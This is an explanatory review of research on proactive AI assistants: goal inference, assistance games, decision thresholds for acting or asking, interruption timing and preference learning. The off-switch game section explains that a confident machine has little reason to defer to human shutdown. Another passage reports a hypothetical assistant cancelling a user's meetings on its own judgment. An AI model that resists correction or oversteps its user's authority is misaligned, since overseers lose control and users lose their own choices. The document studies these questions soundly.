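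LookOut worked out the date in a separate step. It counted from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's mail meant today, and it had rules for phrases such as "grab lunch".

Equal numbers of messages that do and don't call for scheduling are convenient for training a classifier, but real inboxes aren't split evenly. If one message in ten calls for scheduling, a score of 80% from that classifier corresponds to a real probability of about 31%, unless someone corrects for the difference. LookOut could keep learning from its user's own mail, which would help with this over time.

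### Which goal would make this action sensible?

Nobody can collect a thousand labelled examples of everything an office worker might want. Inverse planning avoids the need for them by assuming that people mostly do things that serve their goals. It starts from what someone did and works out which goal would have made that a sensible thing to do, the reverse of planning how to reach a known goal.

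Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use the standard formula for how likely a person with goal $\theta$ is to take action $a$ in situation $s$:

$$P(a\mid s,\theta)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a;\theta)\big)$$

$Q$ is how much the action helps towards the goal, including what it lets the person do afterwards. $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the best action. When $\beta$ is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they get closer to always picking it. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into probabilities for the goals.

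The colleague's "Wednesday" could have meant this week or next, and after reading the message the user opens next week's calendar. Suppose both weeks seemed equally likely beforehand, and that opening the week they care about is worth 1 to the user and opening the other is worth 0. The probability that they want next week is then 62% with $\beta$ at 0.5, 88% with $\beta$ at 2, and 99% with $\beta$ at 5. These figures differ only because of how careful the designer assumed the user was. If the user opened next week only to see when a deadline falls, the highest setting would lead the assistant to assign 99% probability to the wrong week.

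Even perfectly rational behaviour may not settle the matter, because one action can serve two goals equally well. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this puts a ceiling on what a machine can learn from a single action. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. The person wants one of two shapes, and the robot doesn't know which. At one point, a block on top or a block at the side would both be good moves towards an L, while only a block at the side is right for the other shape. Suppose the person wants the other shape and puts a block at the side. If the robot began by giving that shape probability $b$, the most it can reach is

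$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

however rational it takes the person to be. Starting from 20%, it gets to 33%. Whenever $b$ is below a third, the result stays below a half, and the robot goes on to complete the L. If the person places the block on top instead, the robot also completes the L. So the person has no move that gets them what they want.

Their solution is for the robot to treat the action as a deliberate signal. Someone who wants the L and knows that the robot is trying to guess the goal would put the block on top, since that can't suggest the other shape. A block at the side must therefore mean the other shape. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to identify the goal for a certain class of tasks. The method relies on people choosing their moves with the robot in mind. They cite earlier concerns about what happens when people don't, and reply that this kind of robot is more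 responsive to the person's actions anyway. That is a fair answer for blocks, where people can watch the robot and adapt, but users of a mail assistant may not realise that it infers anything from their opening a calendar.

Inverse planning works worst when people act against their own aims. If a user accepts every meeting invitation and then complains of having no time to work, the assistant will infer from the acceptances that the user wants meetings. The $\beta$ in the formula allows for random mistakes, but a habit of saying yes is not random, so further observation makes the assistant more confident in the wrong conclusion.

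### When both sides work towards the same goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with a machine that infers a person's goal only by watching. The first is that the machine may adopt the goal as its own. After watching someone get coffee every morning, it may try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. This is easy to fix by making the machine help the person reach their goal. The harder problem is that inverse planning assumes people act as if they were alone. Someone who wants a robot to learn about making coffee will do things that are inefficient for making one cup, such as showing it where the spare beans are, and the robot might ask what a button does.

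They therefore describe the situation as a game for two players, a human and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. Its parts are:

- the possible states of the world, and the actions open to each player
- the probabilities of what happens next after any pair of actions
- a set of possible goals, $\Theta$, and a reward function $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, which gives the value of the human's and the robot's actions in state $s$ if the goal is $\theta$
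- the starting probabilities of the states and goals, and a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less

At the start the human learns $\theta$ and the robot doesn't. Each can then see what the other does. Both receive the same reward, so both are trying to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

The robot has to learn the goal because it can't score well otherwise, and the human has the same reason to teach it. The robot gets no reward for guessing the goal or winning approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, to play as well as possible, the robot needs only the current state and the probability it currently assigns to each possible goal, not the rest of the history.

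Their example with office supplies shows why people should sometimes choose a slightly worse action when a robot is learning from them. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. The person makes two items by hand while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. But if the robot saw this, it would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the handmade items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

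Two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1-\theta)$, while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever $\theta$ is. The person should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone working alone would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

The researchers also simulated a robot learning to move around a grid from demonstrations. It learned better from demonstrations chosen to teach than from those that simply went for the highest reward. It learned best when it assumed the demonstrator was fairly but not perfectly rational. If it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it assumed perfect rationality, too many different goals led to the same path.

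### Why an uncertain machine has a reason to ask

The same four researchers then studied whether a machine would let a person stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and switching off is worth zero. The robot has only a probability distribution for $U$.

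Suppose the mail assistant has an invitation ready and puts the chance that it is right at 80%. A correct invitation is worth 10 to the user and a wrong one costs 30. Sending it straight away is worth $0.8\times 10-0.2\times 30=2$ on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks, and the user approves the invitation only when it is right, the expected value is $0.8\times 10=8$. The general result is that

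$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

Letting a rational person decide is worth more than the best the machine can do alone whenever the machine gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. The machine's aim of serving the user therefore gives it a reason to ask, without an added rule that makes it defer.

The argument holds only if the machine is unsure and the person chooses well. If the assistant above were 99% sure, asking would be worth only 0.3 more than sending. The model includes no penalty for interrupting the person, and almost any penalty would make sending the better choice. An assistant that is confidently wrong about which Wednesday the colleague meant therefore has hardly any reason to check.

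The other condition fails when people choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. The same problem arises in an office when a user approves every invitation, whether or not it is right. Asking that user is worth 2, the same as sending the invitation without asking.

Assistance games are also limited as a model for everyday tools because their formal definition treats $\theta$ as fixed for the whole game. If a user changes their mind about a meeting, a machine built on this definition can only treat this as evidence that its earlier estimate of what they wanted was wrong. Any goal that the designers left off the list of possible goals also starts with a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

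For years these games were too hard to solve with more than a handful of goals, and earlier studies had fewer than 20. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled one up to more than $10^{400}$ possible goals in the building game Minecraft, where a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. With a standard learning method, the assistant ended up doing almost nothing to help, because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. The paper's own method separates prediction from action. One part of a neural network estimates which block belongs at each location, another predicts the person's next move, and a search procedure uses both to choose what to do.

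People who built houses with this assistant rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. This assistant also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one block off the top, it removed the other extra blocks. Similarly, when a user moves an invitation from this Wednesday to next, a mail assistant should recheck any other dates it worked out in the same way.

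The assumption that people are roughly rational also fit the study's data poorly. Simulated builders that purely maximised reward finished 96% or 97% of a house within five minutes, whereas real people finished 42%. The simulations also predicted people's actual moves poorly. Models that imitated recorded play predicted moves much better but built too slowly, and a combination of imitation and planning came closest to people overall. Laidlaw and colleagues needed only 18 recorded sessions with five people for the imitation. House-building is an easy test in one respect, though, because the goal is a complete plan that doesn't change and every block is either right or wrong, whereas few people know so exactly what they want their week to look like.

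### Predicting the next intention on a phone

With language models, developers can skip the explicit list of goals. They can give a model a written history of what someone did and have it write down what that person probably wants next. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a large test of this for phones. Ninety people let a recorder run on their phones in March and April 2024. Each time they switched apps, a box appeared for them to say briefly what they wanted to do, and the recorder then logged screenshots, taps and typing until the next switch. This produced 13,149 intentions with the actions that followed. AI models generated the rest of the 72,511 intentions in the dataset, but the researchers tested only on data from real people.

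Their system describes each action in words and groups the actions into intentions. It then predicts the next intention from up to 50 past ones, the time, and a profile of the user. If the user accepts the suggestion, the system carries it out.

| What Yan and colleagues measured | Best result |
|---|---|
| Category of the next intention, for people in the training data | 54.2% correct |
| The same model on ten people it had no data from | 43.6% correct |
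| Whole process, from past actions to a finished task | 22.7% successful |
| Carrying out the task when given the true intention | 47.6% successful |

The success rate doubled when the system was told the user's true intention, so wrong guesses were a large part of the problem. Even then, the system failed more than half the time. The commercial models in the comparison, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, date from 2024, and the best predictions came from small open models that the researchers trained further. Newer models would probably do better, especially at carrying out the tasks.

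Scores may improve while the kinds of mistake stay the same. On people it had data from, the best system found every boundary between one intention and the next, but its descriptions of those intentions scored only about 0.5 for similarity to people's own descriptions, where 1 means the same. Most of the weak descriptions were too general or left out details. That is a serious fault in an assistant, because "arrange a meeting with a colleague" is correct for both Wednesdays and doesn't distinguish them.

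Withholding the system's less confident suggestions helped somewhat. When it made a suggestion only if its confidence was at least 0.6, it kept 40% of its predictions, and 29.4% of those succeeded. With a threshold of 0.8, it kept 14%, and still only 34.6% of those succeeded.

The recording method also treats each change of app as the start of a new intention. Someone who reads the colleague's message, looks at the calendar and goes back to reply has one goal, but the recorder prompts them for it three times. If they give up on the meeting halfway through and start clearing out old mail, their goal has changed, but the recorder doesn't prompt them because they are still in the same app.

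### A written picture of the user

Knowing something about a person often makes it easier to guess what they will do next. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, including Horvitz, built a system that watches everything on a person's screen and writes statements about them in ordinary language. They call the result a general user model. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system adds a statement that the user is going to a friend's wedding, with full confidence. It may also add that they need to buy or rent a suit, with a confidence of 0.4, because nothing on the screen showed that they did.

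Each statement is stored with the evidence behind it and a score for how soon it will go out of date. A statement that the user is a doctoral student stays true for years, while one that they are fixing a particular bug may be true for only a few hours. When something new appears, the system looks up related statements and revises them. A separate check is meant to keep out things the user wouldn't want recorded, such as bank passwords. This is Lumière's approach with most of the restrictions removed, since nobody has to list the goals or define a pause in advance. But the confidence scores no longer come from Bayes' rule. A language model generates them as numbers from one to ten, so the researchers had to test whether they were reliable.

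The system used 200 emails from each of 18 people, who then judged its statements about them. The statements were right 76% of the time, and those with the highest confidence were right every time. When the confidence scores were wrong, they were mostly too low. Simpler versions, which couldn't look up earlier statements, were about as accurate, but the full system's confidence matched its accuracy much better, which matters more for a tool that has to decide whether to act.

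The accuracy figure deserves some caution because the study didn't measure how often people would accept statements written about somebody else. One participant praised the system by saying that people should use it "instead of asking for zodiac signs", but horoscopes also seem accurate to the people who read them. Many of the system's statements were similarly broad, such as that someone values their privacy.

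Five people then used an assistant based on the model for five days, with no suggestions on the first day. They judged 79% of its statements about them correct and rated a quarter of its suggestions six or seven out of seven. One participant got a plan for moving house that accounted for their budget, their roommate and the moving date, though half the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. All five were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances, so their ratings may have been generous.

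Several of the failures occurred because the assistant didn't correctly infer what the user wanted. It offered help with things people were just finishing or had already done, because the screen showed what they were working on more clearly than whether they still needed help. It also couldn't see what they did on their phones. In the email study, it inferred with fairly high confidence that a phishing message reflected the recipient's own interests. A mail assistant is especially prone to this mistake because other people write most of what it reads. A sender who wants a meeting can easily make it look as though the user wants one too.

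The researchers also worry that an assistant with an accurate model of someone who puts off work might help them put it off. In their example, an assistant cancels a user's meetings with an advisor to leave more time for ice cream. What most people do differs somewhat from what they would like to do, and a system that watches the screen sees mainly what they do. This is a particular problem once the system starts building up a record of their long-term preferences.

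### What developers tell their models

Even when a user types a request, a model has to decide how far to go beyond the words. AI companies now give written guidance on this. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the goals behind them and any standards the person hasn't stated. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, similarly tells them to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its wording, and to address what the user implied without overstepping.

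Suppose the user types "find half an hour with her this week". An assistant that reads this too literally might book seven on Friday evening because both calendars are empty then. One that reads it too liberally might cancel the user's dentist appointment to free a better time, or invite her manager because the subject is the budget. Most people would recognise all of these as mistakes, so the guidance describes the right behaviour well enough. But the model can't work out from the guidance whether this user would mind a meeting at half past five. It needs evidence about the user, or it has to ask.

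## Deciding whether to act, ask or stay silent

An assistant that is unsure what its user wants can ask, but answering takes the user's attention. Someone at work who has to answer a question about their calendar halfway through a sentence may forget the rest of it. The off-switch game left out this burden, so a machine with any real doubt always did best to ask. Horvitz worked out a rule for LookOut that weighs asking against acting and against doing nothing, and researchers still build on it.

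### Four outcomes and a threshold

In the simplest case, the system can only act or do nothing. The user either has the goal $G$ or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. The designer gives each one a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the user. If $p$ is the probability that the user has the goal, the average results of acting ($A$) and of not acting ($\neg A$) are

$$EU(A)=p\,u(A,G)+(1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

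$$EU(\neg A)=p\,u(\neg A,G)+(1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

The system should act when the result of acting is higher. Setting the two equal and solving for $p$ gives the action threshold:

$$p^*=\frac{u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G)]}$$

The numerator is how much worse it is to act than to stay silent when the user doesn't want help (a false alarm). The second bracket in the denominator is how much worse it is to stay silent than to act when the user does want help (a miss). If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the system should act whenever the user is more likely than not to want help.

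Suppose the mail assistant acts by putting a provisional appointment in the user's calendar and opening it on the screen. This scores 1 if the user wanted a meeting and 0 if they didn't, because the window covers what they were reading and they have to get rid of it. Silence scores 0.4 if they wanted a meeting, since they can still arrange it themselves, and 0.9 if they didn't. A false alarm therefore loses 0.9 points and a miss loses 0.6, so the threshold for acting is $0.9/1.5=0.60$. The user who opened the calendar after reading a message had a 69% chance of wanting a meeting, so the assistant would act. For the user who rarely arranges meetings, the chance after the same click was only 32%, so it would do nothing.

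### Adding a question

Suppose the assistant can also ask "Shall I set up a meeting?" Asking scores 0.85 if the user wants a meeting, slightly less than acting because they have to answer first. If they don't want one, asking scores 0.7, because a question is easier to dismiss than an appointment.

| | User wants a meeting | User doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | $p$ |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.7 | $0.7+0.15p$ |
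| Stay silent | 0.4 | 0.9 | $0.9-0.5p$ |

The assistant should now stay silent when $p$ is below 31%, ask when it is between 31% and 82%, and act when it is above 82%. Silence and asking score the same at the first threshold, and asking and acting score the same at the second. Asking helps most at the old threshold of 60%, where it scores 0.79 while silence and acting each score 0.60. The user at 69% now gets a question. If their message also contains a phrase like "maybe Wednesday afternoon", which raised the probability to 92%, they get an appointment.

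Now suppose the user is preparing for a presentation, so a needless question scores 0.5 instead of 0.7. The thresholds become 0.47 and 0.77. The assistant stays silent more often, as it should, but it also acts on weaker evidence. If a message has a probability of 80%, the assistant would ask a user who wasn't busy, but for this busy user it creates an appointment without asking.

This happens because only the score for asking changed. A busy user presumably minds an unwanted appointment at least as much as an unwanted question. If the score for a wrong action also falls by 0.2, to −0.2, the upper threshold goes back to 0.82 and the lower one stays at 0.47. (Scores can go below zero because only the differences between them matter.) A designer who responds to complaints by lowering the score for asking should therefore check whether the assistant has started acting without asking.

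An assistant needs to estimate more than how busy the user is, because "busy" can mean concentrating or in a hurry. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. But a user in a hurry loses more when the assistant fails to help, which lowers the threshold. Someone preparing for a presentation may be both concentrating and in a hurry.

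A question is also useful only if the answer could change what the assistant does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this into a method for language models. The model lists what the user might want, with probabilities, and simulates the likely answers to several possible questions. It asks the best question only if the expected improvement in its final choice outweighs the burden of asking. The method accounts for what is at stake, whereas a rule such as "ask if less than 90% confident" doesn't. In their tests, guessing an animal correctly was worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10, so the same doubt justified more questions about the illness.

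Their method matched or beat the best of the hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers themselves set the penalty for asking a question and kept it constant, whereas a real user probably finds the fifth question in a row more annoying than the first.

### Making a wrong guess cheaper

Weighing benefits against drawbacks is one of Horvitz's twelve principles for mixed-initiative design, in which either the user or the system may take the next step. Several of the other principles improve the scores. For example, a system should make its wrong guesses easy to dismiss. If the user ignored a question from LookOut's animated character, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer before disappearing when the user was more likely to want help, or when it detected them saying "hmmm". The system should also do less when it is unsure, as LookOut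 did with vague dates, and let users correct or finish its work.

These features change when the assistant should act. If a wrong appointment disappeared by itself and so scored 0.4 instead of 0, the threshold for acting rather than asking would fall from 0.82 to 0.67. Letting the user start the service directly has the opposite effect. The assistant can stay silent more often, because the user can make up for a miss with one click.

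The remaining, broader principles call for automation that is better than doing the job by hand. The system should consider how uncertain it is about the user's goals, pay attention to what the user is doing, and ask when a question would settle something important. It should also behave politely, remember recent exchanges and keep learning. Microsoft's guidelines for AI products retain much of this, including the advice to time interruptions to suit the user's current task and to ask or do less when unsure.

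### Waiting for a better moment

LookOut could estimate what a user wanted as soon as they opened a message, before they had read it. To find out how long it should wait, Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on messages before they started the scheduling service by hand. As messages got longer, this time rose slowly, then steeply, and then leveled off, perhaps because people stop reading a long message once they have found the request.

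LookOut used a curve like this to delay its offers, usually by a few seconds, and could fit a new curve to each user. People may ask for help at a different time than they would welcome an offer, but designers can measure the time of a request without interrupting anyone.

Some delays should be much longer than a few seconds. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, by Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, dates from the same period as LookOut and weighs the disruption of interrupting someone now against the harm of letting a message wait. The method estimates what the user is probably doing from their calendar, the time of day, approaching deadlines, computer activity and sounds in the office, and assigns each activity its own level of disruption. The harm of waiting depends on how urgent the message is and how soon the user would check their mail anyway.

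Suppose the user loses one point for every hour the colleague's request goes unread, because free times on Wednesday are filling up, and they will next look at their mail in an hour and a half. An alert now would prevent a loss of 1.5 points. Interrupting the user loses them 4 points if they are writing and 0.5 if they are browsing, and the assistant estimates a 70% chance that they are writing. The average loss from interrupting is $0.7\times 4+0.3\times 0.5=2.95$ points, which is more than the alert would prevent, so the assistant should hold the alert for now.

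If three such messages arrive, a single alert about all of them is worth 4.5 points. It takes longer to read, but it is still worth sending if its drawbacks subtract 3.5 points. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the values this way can overstate the benefit, since messages that arrive together may concern the same thing.

Interruptions also bother some people more than others. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of this research, describes work by Rosenthal and colleagues in which some people had no objection to notifications at work and others found them very disruptive. In *Eliciting Spoken Interruptions to Inform Proactive Speech Agent Design* (2021), Edwards, Gould and colleagues asked participants to interrupt someone busy with a complex task. Participants spoke up sooner when the matter was urgent, and often used what was happening in the task to choose their moment.

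Waiting can also give the assistant information. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends Horvitz's rule to a series of decisions, in which an assistant that stays silent can keep watching and step in later. Suppose the mail assistant puts the chance that the user wants a meeting at 50%. Asking now scores 0.775. If it waits a few seconds, it can see whether the user opens the calendar. Using the earlier figures for that click, the probability rises to 90% if the user opens it, where acting scores 0.90, and falls to 10% if not, where silence scores 0.85. Waiting scores 0.875 on average, so it is better than asking unless the delay lowers the score by more than 0.1.

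Current AI models often step in without waiting to see whether help is needed. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) showed four models a simulated student's work on a series of problems, a few words at a time. The models stepped in on 90% of the problems, on average less than a fifth of the way through, and most of the models did so even when the student was going to get the answer right. People given the same job with brain teasers stepped in less often and later.

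Finding the right moment can be hard even when the goal is obvious. In *Great! The Next Step Is*, Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell from recordings when someone had finished a step of a physical job, such as binding a notebook, so that a system could give the next instruction. Instructions that come too early can cause mistakes, and late ones waste time. The results varied widely between models and prompting methods, and none was clearly best.

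### Why recent agents interrupt too easily

In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a 2026 survey of intervention timing, An attributes part of the problem to two groups of researchers who have hardly cited each other. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers carefully described how interruptions burden people, but their software could do little once it had interrupted. Researchers building proactive agents since 2024 have capable software, but An argues that they have rediscovered these burdens only in pieces. One project penalises false alarms, another estimates mental effort, and others consider social awkwardness or computing time, but none combines them.

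This seems broadly right, though recent researchers haven't ignored timing. According to *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), which cites Horvitz's paper, new agents increasingly have a separate component that decides whether to speak. But such a component can learn from examples labelled "speak" or "stay silent" without any explicit number for how bad an interruption is. The people who labelled the examples have then decided how much interruptions matter, and a user who minds them more can't correct this by changing a number.

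Some recent systems directly consider whether a message is worth the interruption. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes ProMemAssist, an assistant that estimates what a person is holding in mind during a task. It compares the importance of a spoken message with how much the message would interfere, then delivers it, saves it for later or drops it. *MemoProAgent* (2026) tests an assistant that draws on a year of someone's memories while watching what they see. When the system checked whether a memory was worth an interruption as well as relevant, its score rose from below 10% to 37.5%. The test gave credit only if the assistant also stayed silent the rest of the time. A year of memories makes it easy to find a relevant one, so an assistant that checked only relevance would interrupt constantly.

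An also explains why these systems are hard to train. Health apps can send prompts at random times and measure whether people then do what the prompt encourages. A general assistant has no such agreed measure of success, so developers can't simply train it to time its help well. An proposes a benchmark that explicitly penalizes interruptions.

### PRISM: need, acceptance and a second look

PRISM, which Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, introduced in February 2026, brings the costs back into a language-model agent. It estimates two probabilities, that the user needs help and that they would accept it. These can differ, since a user may accept a neat draft of an invitation that they would have written in ten seconds anyway. PRISM makes an offer only if

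$$p_{\text{accept}}\;\ge\;\frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+p_{\text{need}}\,C_{FN}}$$

where $C_{FA}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. With the mail assistant's costs of 0.9 and 0.6, the threshold is 0.60 if the user certainly needs help, just as in Horvitz's rule. It rises to 0.75 if the chance of need is 50%, and to 0.88 if it is 20%. The derivation counts an offer as a false alarm only when the user rejects it, so help that people accept without needing costs nothing.

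PRISM first makes a quick estimate of the probability of acceptance. If the estimate is within 0.1 of the threshold, PRISM reasons at greater length before deciding, which happened in about 11% of cases. This is sensible because more reasoning is unlikely to change a clear decision.

Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on 233 recorded sequences of coding, writing and everyday activity. It caught 98.9% of the chances to help, and 22.9% of its offers were unwanted, compared with 50.2% for an earlier model trained for the same job. Much of the drop in unwanted offers is due to PRISM's newer base model. Without PRISM's training, that base model missed about a quarter of the chances to help, but 26.7% of its offers were unwanted. The clearest gain from the training was that PRISM missed far fewer chances to help without increasing the share of unwanted offers.

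Three language models, including PRISM's teacher model, judged which offers were wanted. But human judges also preferred PRISM to its teacher, rating 25.9% of PRISM's offers as unwanted, compared with 29.7% of the teacher's.

| When the model reasons at length | Unwanted offers | Time limit met by 95% of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.9% | 176 ms |
| Always | 24.8% | 312 ms |
| Only near the threshold | 21.2% | 196 ms |

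The time savings are convincing, but it is less clear that selective reasoning makes better decisions than reasoning about everything. Widening the margin from 0.1 to 0.15 brought unwanted offers back up to 25.4%, and another table in the paper gives 26.9% for what appears to be the same setting as the best result. An appendix also gives a different threshold, which it describes as the default in the code. This version has $p_{\text{need}}\,C_{FN}$ in the numerator instead of $C_{FA}$, so it equals one minus the correct threshold. This may be only a slip, but a threshold that rose with need would have the opposite of the intended effect.

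### Offering help quietly

How much an offer burdens the user also depends on its form. *Sensible Agent* (Du and Lee, 2025) describes a Google prototype for augmented-reality headsets that chooses both what to suggest and how to suggest it. A model analyzes the headset's camera view, and a separate program detects background noise. In a noisy place, the system shows an icon instead of speaking. A user whose hands are busy cooking can accept by nodding.

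Ten people tried Sensible Agent in 12 everyday situations, such as shopping for groceries or visiting a museum, and compared it with a voice assistant that they had to ask aloud. They rated the mental demand at 21.1 out of 100 with Sensible Agent and 65.0 with the voice assistant. They also preferred Sensible Agent, rating it 6.0 out of 7 and the voice assistant 3.8. But each exchange with Sensible Agent took longer, 28.5 seconds instead of 16.4, because it made a suggestion and then waited for the user to confirm it.

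The voice assistant never started a conversation, so the study can't separate the benefit of a quiet offer from the benefit of not having to ask. It also didn't measure how often people wanted no help. *Jarvis* (2026) compared two forms of offer more directly, using an agent that took part in group conversations. People rated the agent less intrusive when it raised a hand and waited for permission than when it just spoke. But every group experienced the speaking version first, so the difference may be partly due to people getting used to the agent.

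When quiet offers cause little annoyance, a system may make too many of them. Suppose the mail assistant shows a small icon at the edge of the screen, and a needless icon scores 0.85. Under the rule, the assistant should then show one whenever the chance that the user wants a meeting is above 10%. Near that threshold, nine icons in ten are unwanted, and a user who sees forty of them in a day may stop looking. Horvitz's rule applies to each decision separately and doesn't account for how these small annoyances add up. Tang and colleagues address this by limiting the system's interruptions and questions over time.

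### Who sets the numbers

LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Choosing a threshold also implies a view about how many welcome appointments make up for an unwelcome one. A threshold of 60% implies that three welcome appointments just make up for two unwelcome ones, and 90% implies that it takes nine to make up for one. Most people can probably judge this more easily than whether silence should score 0.4 or 0.5.

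PRISM's developers choose the penalties for misses and false alarms, and they can change them without retraining the model. When Fu and colleagues went from treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm to treating it as slightly less bad, unwanted offers fell from 29.6% to 23.2%, but the share of chances to help that PRISM caught also fell, from 100% to 89.6%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed penalties are unrealistic, since a miss matters more near a deadline and an interruption matters less to someone who is visibly stuck.

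Tang and colleagues exclude any action that the user hasn't authorised before they compare the rest, because a large enough expected benefit could otherwise outweigh the lack of permission. For example, if the user has told the assistant not to write to a client, it shouldn't do so even if it calculates that the client almost certainly wants to meet.

The rule also needs well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the messages given a probability of 80% lead to a meeting. Without correction, a classifier like LookOut's can give a score of 80% when the true probability is 31%. If the mail assistant can only act or stay silent, it will act on that score and get an average result of 0.31, whereas staying silent would have averaged 0.75.

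More careful rules can do worse than simple ones when the probability estimates are poor. Fu and colleagues tried three rules on their base model before training it to estimate need and acceptance. They compared the rules by F1, which combines the share of chances to help that a system catches with the share of its offers that are wanted. A fixed threshold of 50% scored 80.7, while the threshold that varied with need scored 70.3. A threshold based only on the two costs scored 46.8 because it missed most of the chances to help. After training, correcting the probabilities against cases with known answers brought a small further improvement.

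An assistant has to detect its mistakes to keep its probabilities accurate, which is difficult when it stays silent. Tang and colleagues point out that a system can see a user reject an offer, but usually can't see whether someone wanted help it never offered. Missed offers are easier to detect in scheduling than in most tasks. If LookOut stayed silent and the user then opened the calendar themselves, it saved the message as an example of one that called for scheduling.

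## Learning one user's preferences, and how that goes wrong

An offer that pleases one user may irritate another. Some people want no meetings before ten, while others want to finish all their meetings by then. An assistant that relies on averages will keep making the same mistakes with anyone whose preferences are unusual. A mail assistant can learn its user's preferences in five main ways.

| Source | Example | What it asks of the user | What it reveals |
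|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | The user rules out meetings before ten | Thinking of the rule and finding where to enter it | What the user believes they want |
| Corrections | The user moves a meeting from nine to eleven | A little work, after each mistake | That the choice was wrong, but not why |
| Observed habits | The user declines most Friday meetings | No effort, but constant observation | What the user does, but not whether they are happy with it |
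| Stored memory | The assistant keeps a remark that the user is avoiding travel | Checking now and then what it has stored | Facts and opinions the user once expressed |
| Similar users | A new manager starts with other managers' usual hours | No effort, but data from other people | What such people tend to want |

The sources of preference data that require the least effort from the user are the hardest to interpret. A setting is an instruction, but someone who declines a Friday meeting may dislike Fridays, dislike the organiser or be on holiday.

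*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these sources in an assistant for smart glasses. Users first describe themselves in sentences such as "I am price-sensitive". When they comment on an offer of help, the system stores the comment with the time and place, and a language model turns these records into preferences for particular situations. If someone says they don't need bus times at a stop they only walk past, the assistant no longer gives them there but still gives them at other stops. A new preference replaces any old one it contradicts.

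Twenty volunteers recorded 92 hours of daily life and marked when they would have wanted help. Learning from their comments reduced unwanted help by 5.8% and raised the F1 score, which also reflects missed chances to help, by 5.1%. Removing their preferences lowered F1 by 15.1%, so what people said about themselves at the start probably mattered more than their later comments. Some remaining mistakes were matters of taste. For example, one volunteer wanted price comparisons for electronics but not for cheap everyday goods.

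### Starting with almost no data

A new assistant has no corrections or habits to learn from, and people may switch it off after early mistakes, before it improves. The usual remedy is to start with what other users want and adapt from there, but this means collecting their data.

Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, instead used 1,000 fictional profiles based on US census statistics. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each person, then played that person reacting to offers of help. This produced about 100,000 examples, labelled by the kind of preference involved, such as when to interrupt, how much control the user keeps and how to phrase a message. The researchers trained a model on these examples that was small enough to run on a phone.

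The small model's decisions to speak or stay silent matched the simulated users' wishes 14.0% of the time before training and 81.7% afterwards. A coin toss would match about half the time, so the untrained model was easy to beat. GPT-4.1 also wrote the training data and played the users in the test. In a further test, the trained assistant's decisions matched 87.5% of the time with GPT-4.1 as the user, but 54.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40.4% with Llama 3.1, so much of what the assistant learned may be how GPT-4.1 simulates people. Adding more simulated users stopped helping after the first hundred, perhaps because the rest mostly repeated the same preferences.

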